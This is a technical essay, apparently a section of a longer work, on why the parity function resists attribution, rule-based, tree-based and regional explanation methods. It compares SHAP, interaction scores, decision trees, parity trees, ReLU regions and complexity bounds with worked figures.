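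Each counterfactual for parity is true, and one may be enough for someone who only wants a different result, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to understand the function. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends offering several different counterfactuals in many situations, but on parity this can mislead users. A user who is told that changing x1 would reverse the decision, and that changing x2 would too, may change both and get the same decision as before. Each counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same, but people could easily miss that condition when they read a list of suggestions.

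The complete list of single flips contains some information, because it determines the certificate. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves a duality between the two kinds of explanation, which the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also sets out. A set of features whose change can alter the output is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it. A certificate with no unnecessary features is a minimal set that includes at least one feature from every one of these minimal sets. For parity, they are the n single features, so the certificate must contain all n.

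But AND has the same list and the same certificate at 11…1. Single flips from one input can't reveal the difference between the two functions, because it appears only after a second flip, which restores the output of parity but not of AND.

### Interactions and the Fourier expansion

If individual features don't explain parity, perhaps scores for groups of features do. Any function of n bits coded as ±1 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of those bits,

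$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad \chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i, \qquad \hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\chi_S(x)\bigr].$$

This is the Fourier expansion, which the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) develop in full. Each χ_S is the parity of the bits in S, and the order of a term is the number of bits in it. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses the AND of two bits as its example. With outputs 0 and 1, its expansion is

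$$\tfrac14 - \tfrac14 x_1 - \tfrac14 x_2 + \tfrac14 x_1x_2.$$

Majority on three bits, with outputs ±1, is ½(x1 + x2 + x3) − ½x1x2x3. Parity on n bits is a single term of order n, with weight 1.

Under uniform inputs, different products are uncorrelated, so each term's squared weight is the variance it accounts for. For majority on 101 bits, the first-order terms account for about 64% of the variance. For parity on n bits, the terms below order n account for none of the variance, so the best least-squares approximation using only those terms is the constant 0.

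A function's degree, which *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) defines as the highest order with a nonzero weight, doesn't capture this difference, because AND, parity and majority on an odd number of bits all have degree n. Parity is unusual because it has no lower-order terms.

SHAP has a similar decomposition for each individual input. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, split the output at x into a joint effect a(S) for every group of features S,

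$$a(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L), \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{a(S)}{|S|}.$$

The second formula shows that SHAP divides each joint effect equally among the features involved. The paper concludes that you can't tell from SHAP values alone whether a model has separate effects or complex interactions. For parity, the only nonzero effect belongs to the group of all n features.

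Interaction scores report joint effects directly, but usually only up to some small order k, since 20 features already form more than a million groups. Bordt and von Luxburg propose one such family, the k-Shapley values. Another is the Shapley-Taylor index. *Faith-Shap* (2022) introduces a third, which *TT-FSI* (2026) describes as the best polynomial of order k under SHAP's weighting of feature subsets. All three are exact when the function has no effects above order k. If there are higher effects, the scores spread them over the smaller groups. Applying the formulas to 20-bit parity with k = 2 gives these multiples of χ(x):

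| Score | Each feature | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (no pairs) | 0.05 | |
| 2-Shapley values | −0.45 | 0.053 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.005 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.086 | 0.014 |
| Actual joint effects | 0 | 0 |

The scores differ even in the sign they give a feature's own effect. These numbers come from how each score handles a 20-feature effect that it can't represent, and none of them reflects anything that a single feature or pair does in parity.

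Raising k avoids this in principle, but it requires far more data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested it on a k-dimensional checkerboard, where a cell's colour is the parity of the sum of its coordinates. They estimated effects up to order 10 with between 100 and 1,000,000 samples. The estimates for three dimensions became precise with enough samples, but for seven the researchers could reliably detect the joint effect without being able to measure it precisely. With too few samples, false lower-order effects appeared.

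Tests on pairs can still find a high-order interaction if they don't average its effects away. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, which changes two features separately and together while holding the others fixed, and checks whether the combined effect is the sum of the separate ones. It runs this check once with the other features at their values in x and once with them at a baseline, then merges overlapping pairs into groups.

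On parity, flipping two bits leaves the output unchanged whatever the other bits are, so every pair fails the additivity check. If the baseline differs from x in every bit, Archipelago should put all n features in one group, and for 20 bits it needs to test only 190 pairs. This is a better result than the capped scores give. However, a sum of all the pairwise products could give the same group, and the group's score is just f(x) − f(x′), so the user learns which features interact but not how.

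### Is equal credit the right answer?

One defense of the attribution methods is that parity is symmetric, meaning that swapping any two bits never changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two variables with the same role, and the same values in the input and baseline, should get the same attribution, and the Shapley value rests on a similar symmetry condition. If the n attributions must be equal and sum to χ(x), each must be χ(x)/n. No method that meets these conditions could do better, so the fault lies in asking for one number per feature.

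This defence is correct in substance, and dropping symmetry gives a worse result, as XGBoost's scores of 1 and 0 show. But the defence establishes only that the credit is divided fairly. It doesn't justify reading χ(x)/n as the amount by which a feature pushes the output towards its value, which is how people naturally read such numbers. For parity this reading is false at every step, because the expected output stays at 0 until the last feature is known and then moves to χ(x).

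A function with strong interactions can still be easy to explain by other means. Bordt and von Luxburg make this point about the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input based on the most similar training examples. It had very high-order interactions in their tests, yet one can explain a prediction by describing the procedure and showing the examples it used.

A user can also check whether additive attributions such as SHAP values suit a model. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove that users can rely on SHAP to answer questions about a class of functions only if the class has no feature interactions. They recommend training an additive model (a sum of functions of one feature each) on the same task. If it can't match the original model's accuracy, the user should be wary of the SHAP values. Parity fails this check about as badly as possible, because its least-squares additive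 fit under uniform inputs is a constant.

Attributions can still be useful on parity when most features are irrelevant. In the earlier example of the XOR of two unknown features out of 1,000, where the greedy search for anchors can fail, exact SHAP values are ±1/2 for those two features and zero for the others. The simplified LIME also finds them at q = 0.9, with weights of size 1.6 and a fit that explains 78% of the variance, because only the relevant features count towards n in its formula. The user can then try all four combinations of the two features to work out the rule. If the function is parity on all 1,000 features, SHAP gives each of them ±0.001, so the user can't rule any out.

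## How many pieces does parity need, and when does splitting the inputs pay?

A user who can't explain one output of parity with a short rule might instead try to explain all the outputs with many rules, as a decision tree or a DNF does. The question is then how many rules are needed.

### Counting the pieces

Suppose first that each piece is a subcube with a single output. A certificate for parity includes every feature, so each piece contains just one input. Parity therefore needs 2^n pieces, one for each row of its truth table. A DNF describes only the inputs with output 1, half of the total, so it needs 2^(n−1) terms with n conditions each. Allowing terms to overlap doesn't reduce this number, because each term covers only one input.

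We could let each piece hold a more flexible rule. A linear rule returns 1 if a weighted sum of the features reaches some cut-off. Constants, single features, AND and majority are all linear rules. On a subcube with one free bit, parity is that bit or its negation, so a linear rule is enough. On a subcube with two free bits, parity is XOR or its negation, and no linear rule computes either. To see why, let g be the weighted sum minus the cut-off. Whatever the weights are,

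$$g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(0,1) + g(1,0).$$

For XOR, both terms on the left would have to be negative and both on the right at least zero, which is impossible. The negation of XOR fails in the same way. A piece with a linear rule therefore covers at most two inputs, so parity still needs 2^(n−1) pieces.

The global rule x1 ⊕ x2 ⊕ … ⊕ xn uses n − 1 XOR operations.

| Description of parity | n = 10 | n = 20 |
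|---|---|---|
| Pieces with a constant output | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Terms in a DNF | 512 | 524,288 |
| Pieces with a linear rule | 512 | 524,288 |
| XOR operations in the global rule | 9 | 19 |

Reading the DNF for 20 bits at one term per second would take about six days. Each additional feature adds one XOR to the global rule and doubles the other numbers.

The global rule is short even without XOR, which the pieces can't use. We can build each XOR from two ANDs, an OR and some negations, so the rule for 20 bits needs only 57 AND and OR gates. It is short mainly because it can reuse intermediate results. Once we have the parity of the first ten bits, we can use that one value in place of those bits, while we have to compute every term of the DNF from the raw features.

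### Stopping early

A smaller tree might still be useful if it were right most of the time. Suppose a tree has s leaves, and t of them contain a single input. The tree can be right on those t inputs. Every other leaf leaves at least one feature free, so by the pairing argument it is right on exactly half of its inputs. The tree is then right on t + (2^n − t)/2 inputs, and since t is at most s,

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac12 + \frac{s}{2^{n+1}}.$$

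For 20-bit parity, a tree with 1,000 leaves is right on at most 50.05% of inputs. Reaching 95% accuracy takes at least 943,719 leaves, 90% of the number needed for a perfect tree. The same bounds hold for any division of the inputs into subcubes with constant outputs, whether or not it comes from a tree.

Linear rules do a little better. OR, for example, agrees with XOR on three of the four inputs. On all 20 bits, the rule "at least 11 ones" agrees with parity on 58.8% of inputs, even though the best least-squares linear fit is a constant. The rule beats chance because its cut-off falls between 10 and 11 ones, two very common counts, and it classifies both correctly. No other linear rule does better on 20 bits, and the advantage over chance shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

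### A function that splits well

A multiplexer with three address bits and eight data bits has 11 inputs and 2,048 rows in its truth table. If we fix the address at 101, which is binary for 5, the function returns data bit 5 on all 256 remaining inputs. The eight addresses give eight such regions, each with a rule of the form "return this data bit". If the function must be constant on each piece, we can split each region again on its own data bit, which gives 16 pieces with four conditions each, so every input has a certificate of size 4.

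Fixing the three address bits of the multiplexer leaves a function of one bit, while fixing any three bits of 11-bit parity leaves parity on the other eight bits or its negation. Splitting the multiplexer only partway is also useful. A tree that reads the address, and then reads the selected data bit at only four of the eight addresses, has 12 leaves and is right on 75% of inputs.

Splitting the inputs also corrects the attributions. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) study a model that uses one pair of features when x6 is at most zero and another pair when it is positive. They show that SHAP generally gives credit to both pairs at every input, because it averages over cases in which x6 is unknown and so includes effects from the half of the model that doesn't apply to that input.

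The same happens on the 11-bit multiplexer. With outputs of ±1, the selected data bit gets a SHAP value of size 0.47. The other seven data bits have no influence on the output while the address stays the same, but they get values of size 0.11, 0.05 or 0.03, depending on how many address bits would have to change to select them. If we compute SHAP values separately within each region, only the selected data bit gets any credit.

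### Five functions compared

Eleven bits also suit the other functions. The table gives the smallest possible number of pieces for each function. Its gate counts cover two-input gates, including XOR gates, but not negations.

| Function on 11 bits | Size of smallest certificate | Constant pieces | Pieces with a linear rule | Gates in a global rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 (11 for the all-ones input) | 12 | 1 | 10 |
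| Majority | 6 | 924 | 1 | about 40 |
| Multiplexer | 4 | 16 | 8 | 21 |
| Parity | 11 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 10 |
| Typical random function | mostly 8 or 9 | at least about 250 | at least about 125 | more than 150 |

The entries for the random function come from counting arguments. A typical random function is constant on very few subcubes with more than eight inputs. There are also far more functions than small circuits, so most functions have no small circuit.

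Majority needs at least 924 constant pieces, almost half as many as parity needs. An input with exactly six ones has output 1, and its piece must fix all six, because turning any of them off would change the output. So no two such inputs can share a piece, and there are 462 of them. The 462 inputs with exactly five ones need their own pieces for the same reason.

But majority is a linear rule, so one linear piece is enough. Majority is also easier than parity to approximate with constant pieces. A six-leaf tree that takes the majority vote of three bits is right on 69% of inputs, while a six-leaf tree for 11-bit parity is right on exactly half. A function may therefore need many constant pieces only because constants are the wrong kind of rule for it. Parity is the only function in the table that has a short global rule but needs many pieces whether they are constant or linear.

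### Finding where to split

These counts assume we already know where to split, but in practice a program has to find the splits. ID3, C4.5 and CART, the standard programs for building decision trees, work greedily. They split on the feature that best separates the two outputs, then do the same in each half. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) explain in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* that, with uniform inputs, this feature is the one most strongly correlated with the output.

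Their example of what can go wrong is the XOR of two unknown features out of n. Neither relevant feature helps on its own, as in the greedy search for anchors, so a greedy program may split on irrelevant features until the tree has on the order of 2^n leaves, although four leaves are enough.

A similar problem arises with continuous features. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) studies a square whose four quarters have labels in an XOR pattern. A greedy tree makes its first cut at random and then cuts each side at the midpoint in the other direction. If the first cut is vertical at 0.3, the tree mislabels the strip between 0.3 and 0.5, which is a fifth of the square. A tree of the same depth whose first cut is at 0.5 makes no errors.

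Blanc and colleagues repair the greedy method by scoring each feature on its correlations in small groups as well as alone. With bits written as ±1, the score of feature i is

$$\sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \le d} (1-\delta)^{|S|}\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[f(x)\prod_{j \in S} x_j\Bigr]^2,$$

where δ makes large groups count for less. For the XOR of two features, those two get a score of (1 − δ)² and all others get zero, so the program finds them at once. For any function that a tree with s leaves approximates well, Blanc and colleagues guarantee a tree with not much more error whose size depends on s and the permitted extra error, but not on n. Parity on all n bits has s = 2^n, so the guarantee says nothing useful about it.

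Another remedy is to look ahead. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) constructs data whose labels mostly follow the parity of some features, while other features correlate weakly with the label. A greedy tree splits on the weakly correlated features, and its accuracy stays near 50%. The paper's algorithm, LicketySPLIT, tries each possible first split, completes the tree greedily, and keeps the best result. This works if one correct split makes the other features informative, but fails if parity on three or more bits is hidden among irrelevant features, because the first correct split leaves parity on at least two bits, which greedy splitting can't detect.

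### Splitting until explanations agree

Regional explanation methods also build trees, but they try to make the features' effects consistent within each region instead of making the output constant. Part of the reason is that explanation methods often contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

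*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) traces the disagreement between three common methods, partial dependence, permutation importance and SHAP, to interactions between features. Partial dependence measures a feature's effect averaged over all the other features. Permutation importance measures how much the output changes if we replace the feature with random values and keep the others fixed. The three methods agree if the model is additive. When several features interact, partial dependence ignores their joint effect, SHAP divides it equally among them, and permutation importance assigns all of it to each feature. On 20-bit parity, each feature therefore gets a score of size 0 from partial dependence, 0.05 from SHAP and 1 from permutation importance.

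Laberge and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a model that returns x0 if x1 is at least zero and x2 otherwise. The model is in effect a multiplexer with x1 as its only address bit. FD-Trees, their method, splits the inputs at x1 = 0.02, and the three explanation methods then agree closely on each side of the split.

*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) is the earliest of these tree-based methods. It explains the effect of one feature at a time. For each input, it varies that feature, holds the others fixed, and records the output as a curve. The average of these curves is the partial dependence. REPID shifts each curve so that its mean is zero, then measures how far the curves are from their average. It chooses the split on another feature that reduces this spread the most, then repeats this in each part.

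### Why the first split works on XOR but not on longer parities

We can work out what REPID does on parity by writing bits as ±1 again. If we vary x_j and hold the other bits fixed, the output is x_j times the slope

$$c_j(x) = \prod_{i \ne j} x_i.$$

The slope is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. The average curve is therefore flat, and the spread, which is the variance of the slope, is 1. Now split the inputs on another feature x_k. The slope becomes

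$$c_j(x) = x_k \prod_{i \ne j,k} x_i,$$

where x_k is constant within each half. For XOR, there are no other features, so the slope is +1 throughout one half and −1 throughout the other. The spread drops from 1 to 0 with one split. For parity on three or more bits, the remaining product is still +1 or −1 equally often in each half, so the spread stays at 1. It stays there until the splits have fixed all n − 1 other features. REPID stops when no split improves its criterion, so on parity with at least three bits it should return one region and a flat average curve.

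FD-Trees can use a different loss, the squared error of the best additive description of the model in each region. This loss behaves the same way on parity with uniform inputs.

GADGET (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023, *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*) adds up the spread over all the features of interest and uses one tree for all of them. Splitting on x_k then always reduces the total slightly, because x_k is constant within each half and contributes no spread there.

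| Criterion, before and after the first split | XOR | 3-bit parity | 20-bit parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decision tree: error of the best constant | ½ → ½ | ½ → ½ | ½ → ½ |
| REPID: spread for one feature | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| FD-Trees: error of the best additive description | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GADGET: total spread over all features | 2 → 0 | 3 → 2 | 20 → 19 |

The regional methods can detect XOR, which an ordinary greedy tree can't, because they can fit an additive effect in each region instead of only a constant. This lets them handle parity on one more bit than the tree can.

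GADGET's reduction from 20 to 19 doesn't mean the interaction has become simpler. After three levels of splits, the total spread would be 17, a 15% reduction, but each of the eight regions would still contain 17-bit parity or its negation. The small reduction does help if only a few features matter. With three-bit parity hidden among 1,000 features, splitting on a relevant feature reduces the total from 3 to 2, while splitting on an irrelevant one leaves it at 3.

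Herbinger and colleagues prove that GADGET eventually removes all the spread if it can split on every interacting feature. For parity, that takes 2^(n−1) regions, the same number we found for pieces with a linear rule. With 20 features, most regions would be empty in any ordinary data set.

GRANITE, the 2026 framework introduced earlier, includes REPID, GADGET and FD-Trees as special cases. Herbinger and colleagues define its criterion as the disagreement between two chosen explanations. GRANITE grows the whole tree to a set depth and only then removes splits that haven't reduced the disagreement enough. A first split with no immediate benefit can therefore survive if later splits reduce the disagreement enough. With a depth limit of three, GRANITE should be able to divide four-bit parity into eight regions with no disagreement left, but pruning late doesn't help much with 20 bits. GRANITE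 can also allow interactions between pairs of features and split only to remove larger ones. On n-bit parity, this would halve the number of regions to 2^(n−2).

Amoukou and Brunel's R-LOCO method clusters inputs instead of splitting them greedily. For each input, it measures how much worse the best possible model does without a given feature, then groups inputs with similar scores. On parity, removing any one feature makes the best least-squares prediction 0 everywhere, so every feature gets the same score at every input. All inputs should therefore end up in one cluster, with all features equally important.

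### Results on real data

The regional methods do much better on real tabular data than on parity. The last column of the table shows the share of the spread or disagreement that disappears after splitting.

| Method | Data and model | Regions | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPID | Titanic survival, random forest, effect of age | at most 8 | 64% |
| GADGET | Predicted risk of reoffending, support vector machine | 4 | 86% |
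| GADGET | Hourly bike rentals, random forest | 2 | 88% |
| GADGET | Spam e-mails, random forest | 5 | 67% |
| GRANITE | Hourly bike rentals, boosted trees | at most 2, 4 and 8 | 70%, 88% and 96% |

The bike rentals resemble a multiplexer, with the type of day selecting a daily pattern much as an address bit selects a data bit. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the average over all days describes neither pattern well. GADGET splits the data by whether the day is a working day. GRANITE's figures measure disagreement on test data and are nearly the same for a neural network and a random forest. The two methods' percentages aren't directly comparable, because GADGET's 88% covers only the hour and the type of day, while GRANITE's figures cover all ten features.

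The reoffending data show why a user might want the regions. A single global curve shows only the average effect, and on average the model predicts only a slightly higher risk for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. GADGET divides 3,373 defendants first by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes. The gap is larger for older defendants with many prior crimes and for younger ones with few, and Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias there.

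The spam data had 57 features. The researchers first discarded those with little spread, then those whose interactions could have arisen by chance, which left 12. The 67% refers to these 12 features.

These methods can sometimes handle high-order interactions. In one simulation, Herbinger and colleagues made the slope of x1 depend on up to three other features, so the correct number of regions was five. GADGET with partial dependence found a median of five. Even the first split helps in this simulation because the slope is positive on one side and negative on the other, whereas on parity the average slope is zero on both sides. A version of GADGET that computed SHAP values only once, before splitting, found a median of two, because SHAP divides joint effects among the features, which makes high-order interactions look weaker than they are.

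These results are encouraging, but a high percentage only means that feature effects have become more consistent within each region. It doesn't measure how accurately a user could predict the model's output from the regional curves. The regions can also be wrong when features are strongly correlated. In another simulation, with a correlation of 0.9, GADGET with partial dependence chose the wrong feature for splitting a neural network's inputs in 30% of runs.

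Herbinger and colleagues note that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, and that smooth changes may require many regions. For the product x1·x2, one split is enough if both features are ±1. If both are uniform between −1 and 1, the slope in x1 equals x2, so it varies continuously. Dividing the range of x2 into m equal intervals removes a fraction 1 − 1/m² of the slope's variance. Two regions remove 75%, four remove about 94%, and ten remove 99%.

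One can also group the features that interact instead of splitting the inputs. Laberge and Ahmad prove in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* that if the groups don't interact with each other, the different methods all give the same explanation. For a model with a few small groups, grouping could give a much shorter explanation than a list of regions. On parity, all n features must go into one group, as with Archipelago.

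## Does parity still resist when the pieces may have other shapes?

The pieces so far were subcubes, because rules and decision trees describe inputs by fixing individual features. Grouping inputs by their number of ones suits parity much better. All inputs with the same number of ones have the same parity, so 20-bit parity needs only 21 pieces, one for each count from 0 to 20. A tree can find the right piece with five questions of the form "are there at least k ones?", since five yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 32 cases. The pieces can also be much larger than subcubes on which parity is constant, which contain only one input each. The piece for seven ones contains 77,520 inputs, about 7% of the total.

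A tree does even better if each node can test the parity of any set of features. Zhang and Shi (2010) study these parity decision trees in *On the parity complexity measures of Boolean functions*. An ordinary test is the special case where the set has one feature. For parity on all n features, one test is enough, so the tree has two leaves.

Zhang and Shi extend certificates in the same way. A parity certificate for x is a list of equations that x satisfies, such as x1 ⊕ x4 = 1 and x2 ⊕ x3 ⊕ x7 = 0, which together fix the output. Its size is the number of equations, not counting any that follow from the others. The inputs that satisfy all the equations form an affine subspace, which is a subcube if every equation involves only one feature. Every input of n-bit parity has an ordinary certificate of size n and a parity certificate of size 1.

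The table gives the smallest number of pieces with a constant output for four functions on 20 bits.

| Function on 20 bits | Subcubes | Ranges of the number of ones | Affine subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1,048,576 | 21 | 2 |
| AND | 21 | 2 | 21 |
| Multiplexer with 4 address bits | 32 | impossible | at most 32 |
| Typical random function | more than 100,000 | impossible | more than 16,000 |

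Parity is the hardest of the four functions in the first column and the easiest in the last. How hard a function is to explain piece by piece therefore depends on both the function and the language used to describe the pieces. Counting ones doesn't help with the multiplexer, because two inputs with the same number of ones can have different outputs. Parity equations don't help with AND, because singling out the one input with output 1 takes 20 equations of either kind.

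### The cost of the boundaries

If pieces can have any shape, every Boolean function needs at most two, one for each output. For parity, these are the inputs with an odd number of 1s and the inputs with an even number, which restates the function's definition. The number of pieces therefore means little unless we also count what it takes to describe their boundaries.

For parity, the boundary between the two pieces takes few bits to describe. There are 2^20 sets of features to choose from, so naming one takes 20 bits, compared with about 4.3 bits for naming one of 20 features. A parity question therefore takes almost five times as many bits as a question about one feature, but a single parity question is enough. For a random function, describing the boundary takes as many bits as writing out the truth table.

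The two-piece description of parity is therefore short, but it just repeats the global rule. Saying that an input has output 1 because it belongs to the odd piece only restates the output. "This input has seven ones" is a better explanation because it describes the input without mentioning the output, but checking it still requires reading all 20 features. No choice of shapes can avoid this, because flipping any unread feature would change the output.

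### Is a parity question just a new feature?

One might object that parity questions only make up for a bad choice of features. Suppose we replace x1 with a new feature y = x1 ⊕ x2 ⊕ … ⊕ xn and keep the others. No information is lost, because we can recover x1 from y and the rest. Parity now equals y, so every input has a certificate of size 1. This replacement is an invertible linear change of variables, which means that each new feature is the parity of some old ones and the old features can be recovered from the new ones.

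Zhang and Shi prove that a change of variables can't always replace parity questions. For infinitely many n, some functions of n features have a parity tree of depth log₂ n + 4 but need an ordinary tree of depth at least n/4 after any invertible linear change of variables. With 1,024 features, the parity tree needs 14 questions and the ordinary tree needs at least 256.

Their functions resemble a multiplexer. With n = 1,024, the tree first reads 13 ordinary features, whose values select one of 8,192 branches. On each branch, it returns the parity of a randomly chosen set of features. A change of variables creates only 1,024 new features, so it can't turn all 8,192 unrelated parities into single features.

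The proof makes this precise by counting. Fix one change of variables. Each final question is still a random parity, and a random set contains about n/2 features. By a standard bound on coin tosses, the chance that it contains at most n/4 is no more than e^(−n/8). The 13 answers already known can shorten the final parity by cancelling some of its features, but there are only 8n ways to combine them, so the chance rises to at most 8n·e^(−n/8). An ordinary tree can be shallower than n/4 only if this happens at all 8n places. There are at most 2^(n²) changes of variables, so the chance that any of them works is at most

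$$2^{n^2}\left(8n\,e^{-n/8}\right)^{8n} = (8n)^{8n}\left(\frac{2}{e}\right)^{n^2},$$

which tends to zero as n grows. For n = 1,024 it is already far too small to matter, so almost every function built in this way has the stated property.

Even a parity tree for such a function is long to write down. Each output needs only 14 answers, but the 8,192 random sets take about 8.4 million bits.

Parity questions also don't help with some functions that need many ordinary questions. *A composition theorem for parity kill number* (O'Donnell, Sun and colleagues, 2018) studies how many parity equations it takes to make a function constant. One example starts with the majority of three bits, replaces each bit with the majority of three new bits, and continues for k levels. We can make the result constant by fixing two of every three inputs at each level, which means fixing 2^k features. The paper's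 theorem implies that fewer parity equations are not enough. With four levels, the function has 81 features and needs 16 conditions whether or not we allow parities. The paper proves similar growth for any function composed with itself in this way, except parity functions.

### The linear regions of a neural network

Some neural networks divide their inputs into pieces by construction. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, in which case the unit is on, and outputs 0 otherwise. The inputs with the same on-off pattern form a region with flat faces, on which the network computes a single linear function.

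Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, use this to extract exact local explanations. Their method, OpenBox, runs an input through the network, records the state of each unit, and multiplies out the weights. The result is the linear function that applies to the input, together with the inequalities that bound its region. LIME fits a linear function to samples and may fit badly, while this one has no error anywhere in its region. (If the network ends by converting scores into probabilities, the linear functions describe the scores.)

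XOR is a good test of what a reader can learn from such a description. *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) extends XOR from the four corners of a square to the whole square. The simplest extension is |x − y|, which has two linear regions separated by the diagonal. Two ReLU units can compute it, since |x − y| = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

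Schlüter and colleagues trained two networks of the same design with different training settings, and say they couldn't get a good solution from substantially smaller ones. They converted each network into an equivalent tree whose questions are linear inequalities and whose leaves are linear functions. Both networks were close to XOR at the corners, but their trees were much larger than the two-region solution.

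Because the trees are exact, subtracting one from the other also shows every place where the networks differ. The largest differences were in the middle of the square, where eight regions had a difference above 0.3. With the outputs rounded to 0 or 1, the networks agreed in the middle and disagreed along the borders between the two classes.

This is useful to someone who needs to know how the networks behave on the whole square. But XOR as a Boolean function has only four inputs, the corners of the square, so most of the detail is about points that aren't inputs to XOR. An exact list of regions describes how one network extends XOR to the rest of the square, and two networks that compute the same Boolean function can have very different lists. The tree can also grow exponentially with the size of the network.

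The number of regions doesn't have to be large for parity, however. Let s be the sum of the features, and consider a zigzag line that rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at s = 2, and so on. At whole numbers it equals parity. A network with n ReLU units can compute

$$s - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-2) - \cdots,$$

which has n linear regions, each a slab between two parallel planes. For 20 bits, that is 20 regions, compared with 524,288 subcubes with a linear rule on each.

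In any one slab, the features all have weight +1 or all have weight −1. A reader who sees only one slab might conclude that the network adds up the features or subtracts them. We see that the sign alternates only when we look at the slabs in order. Every Boolean input except 00…0 and 11…1 lies on a border between two slabs, so its linear explanation depends on which of the two we choose.

### Random functions resist in every language

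A better choice of pieces makes parity easy. In a sense, every function is easy in some language, because we could invent a one-word name for it. But if we fix the language first, a counting argument shows that almost every function is hard.

Start with certificates on 20 bits. A rule that fixes 14 features leaves 64 inputs, and a random function gives them all the same output with probability 2^(−63). Multiplying by the number of such rules gives a bound on the chance that any of them is a certificate:

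$$\binom{20}{14}\,2^{14}\cdot 2^{-63} \approx 7\times 10^{-11}.$$

A certificate remains a certificate when features are added to it, so the bound for 14 features also covers smaller certificates. Nearly every function on 20 bits therefore has no certificate with fewer than 15 features. For most inputs of a typical function, the smallest certificate has 17 features.

Allowing rules to make some errors doesn't help much either. There are about 189 million rules with ten conditions, each covering 1,024 inputs. By a similar calculation, the probability is above 99.99% that none of them predicts either output of a random function with a precision above 62%. For parity the precision is exactly 50%, so it would be hard to distinguish the two kinds of function from short rules alone.

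Affine subspaces are a much richer set of pieces, but the same argument applies. A typical random function on 20 bits isn't constant on any affine subspace with 128 or more inputs, so each piece has at most 64 inputs and a division needs at least 16,384 pieces.

*Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (Paraashar and Saurabh, 2026) gives another way to see this. With outputs of ±1, the squared weights in a function's Fourier expansion add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and use their entropy to measure how spread out they are. Suppose we divide the inputs with one of the two outputs into affine subspaces. The paper proves that the entropy is at most a constant times the average number of equations defining an input's subspace, averaged over all inputs, with those that have the other output counted as zero. Parity has a single Fourier term, so its entropy is 0. A random function's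 weights are spread over nearly all 2^n terms, and its entropy is close to n, so the average number of equations must grow in proportion to n.

Parity differs most clearly from random functions in having a short global rule. There are 2^1,048,576 functions on 20 bits, but any fixed language has fewer than 2^1,000,001 descriptions of at most a million bits, so the share of functions with a description that short is below 2^(−48,575). Parity is one of these rare functions in any language that can count or repeat an XOR, although it lacks short certificates, as most Boolean functions do.

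### Explanation as a short description

These arguments suggest measuring an explanation by its length in a general-purpose language instead of by a number of pieces. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, does this using Kolmogorov complexity. This measure, written K(g), counts the bits in the shortest program for a function g. The explanation error of f at length k is then

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{K(g)\le k} \text{error}(f,g),$$

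the smallest error that any program of at most k bits can achieve. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, so the choice of language matters little for very complex functions.

A short loop that reads the bits and switches its answer at every 1 computes parity for any n. If such a loop counts as an explanation, then parity has a short, exact explanation, and lacks one only when explanations must be made of rules.

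Rao also shows that random functions are hard to approximate, but states the result too strongly. According to the theorem, nearly every random function differs on at least a quarter of its inputs from every function whose description is shorter than the truth table by a little more than n bits. But we can list the correct outputs for slightly more than half of the inputs and use the more common output for the rest. This description gives the right output on more than three quarters of the inputs and takes little more than half as many bits as the truth table. Rao's counting argument works for descriptions up to about 18% of the length of the truth table, or about 189,000 bits for 20 features.

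Rao further claims that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones. One part of the argument is a lemma that, at a given length, the best local explanation has a worst-case error no larger than that of the best global one, because any global explanation also works on a neighbourhood. The lemma is correct, but it allows the two errors to be equal. For parity, the short loop has no error either locally or globally. If we allow only constant outputs, the worst-case error is 1 on the whole cube and still 1 on the neighbourhood containing only x and its single flips.

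The stronger part assumes that the number of features d is fixed and that f is smooth, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Rao then bounds the length of an explanation with error at most δ. For a global explanation, the bound grows like (L/δ)^d, apart from a logarithmic factor. For an explanation that covers a ball of radius r around x, it grows only like log(Lr/δ).

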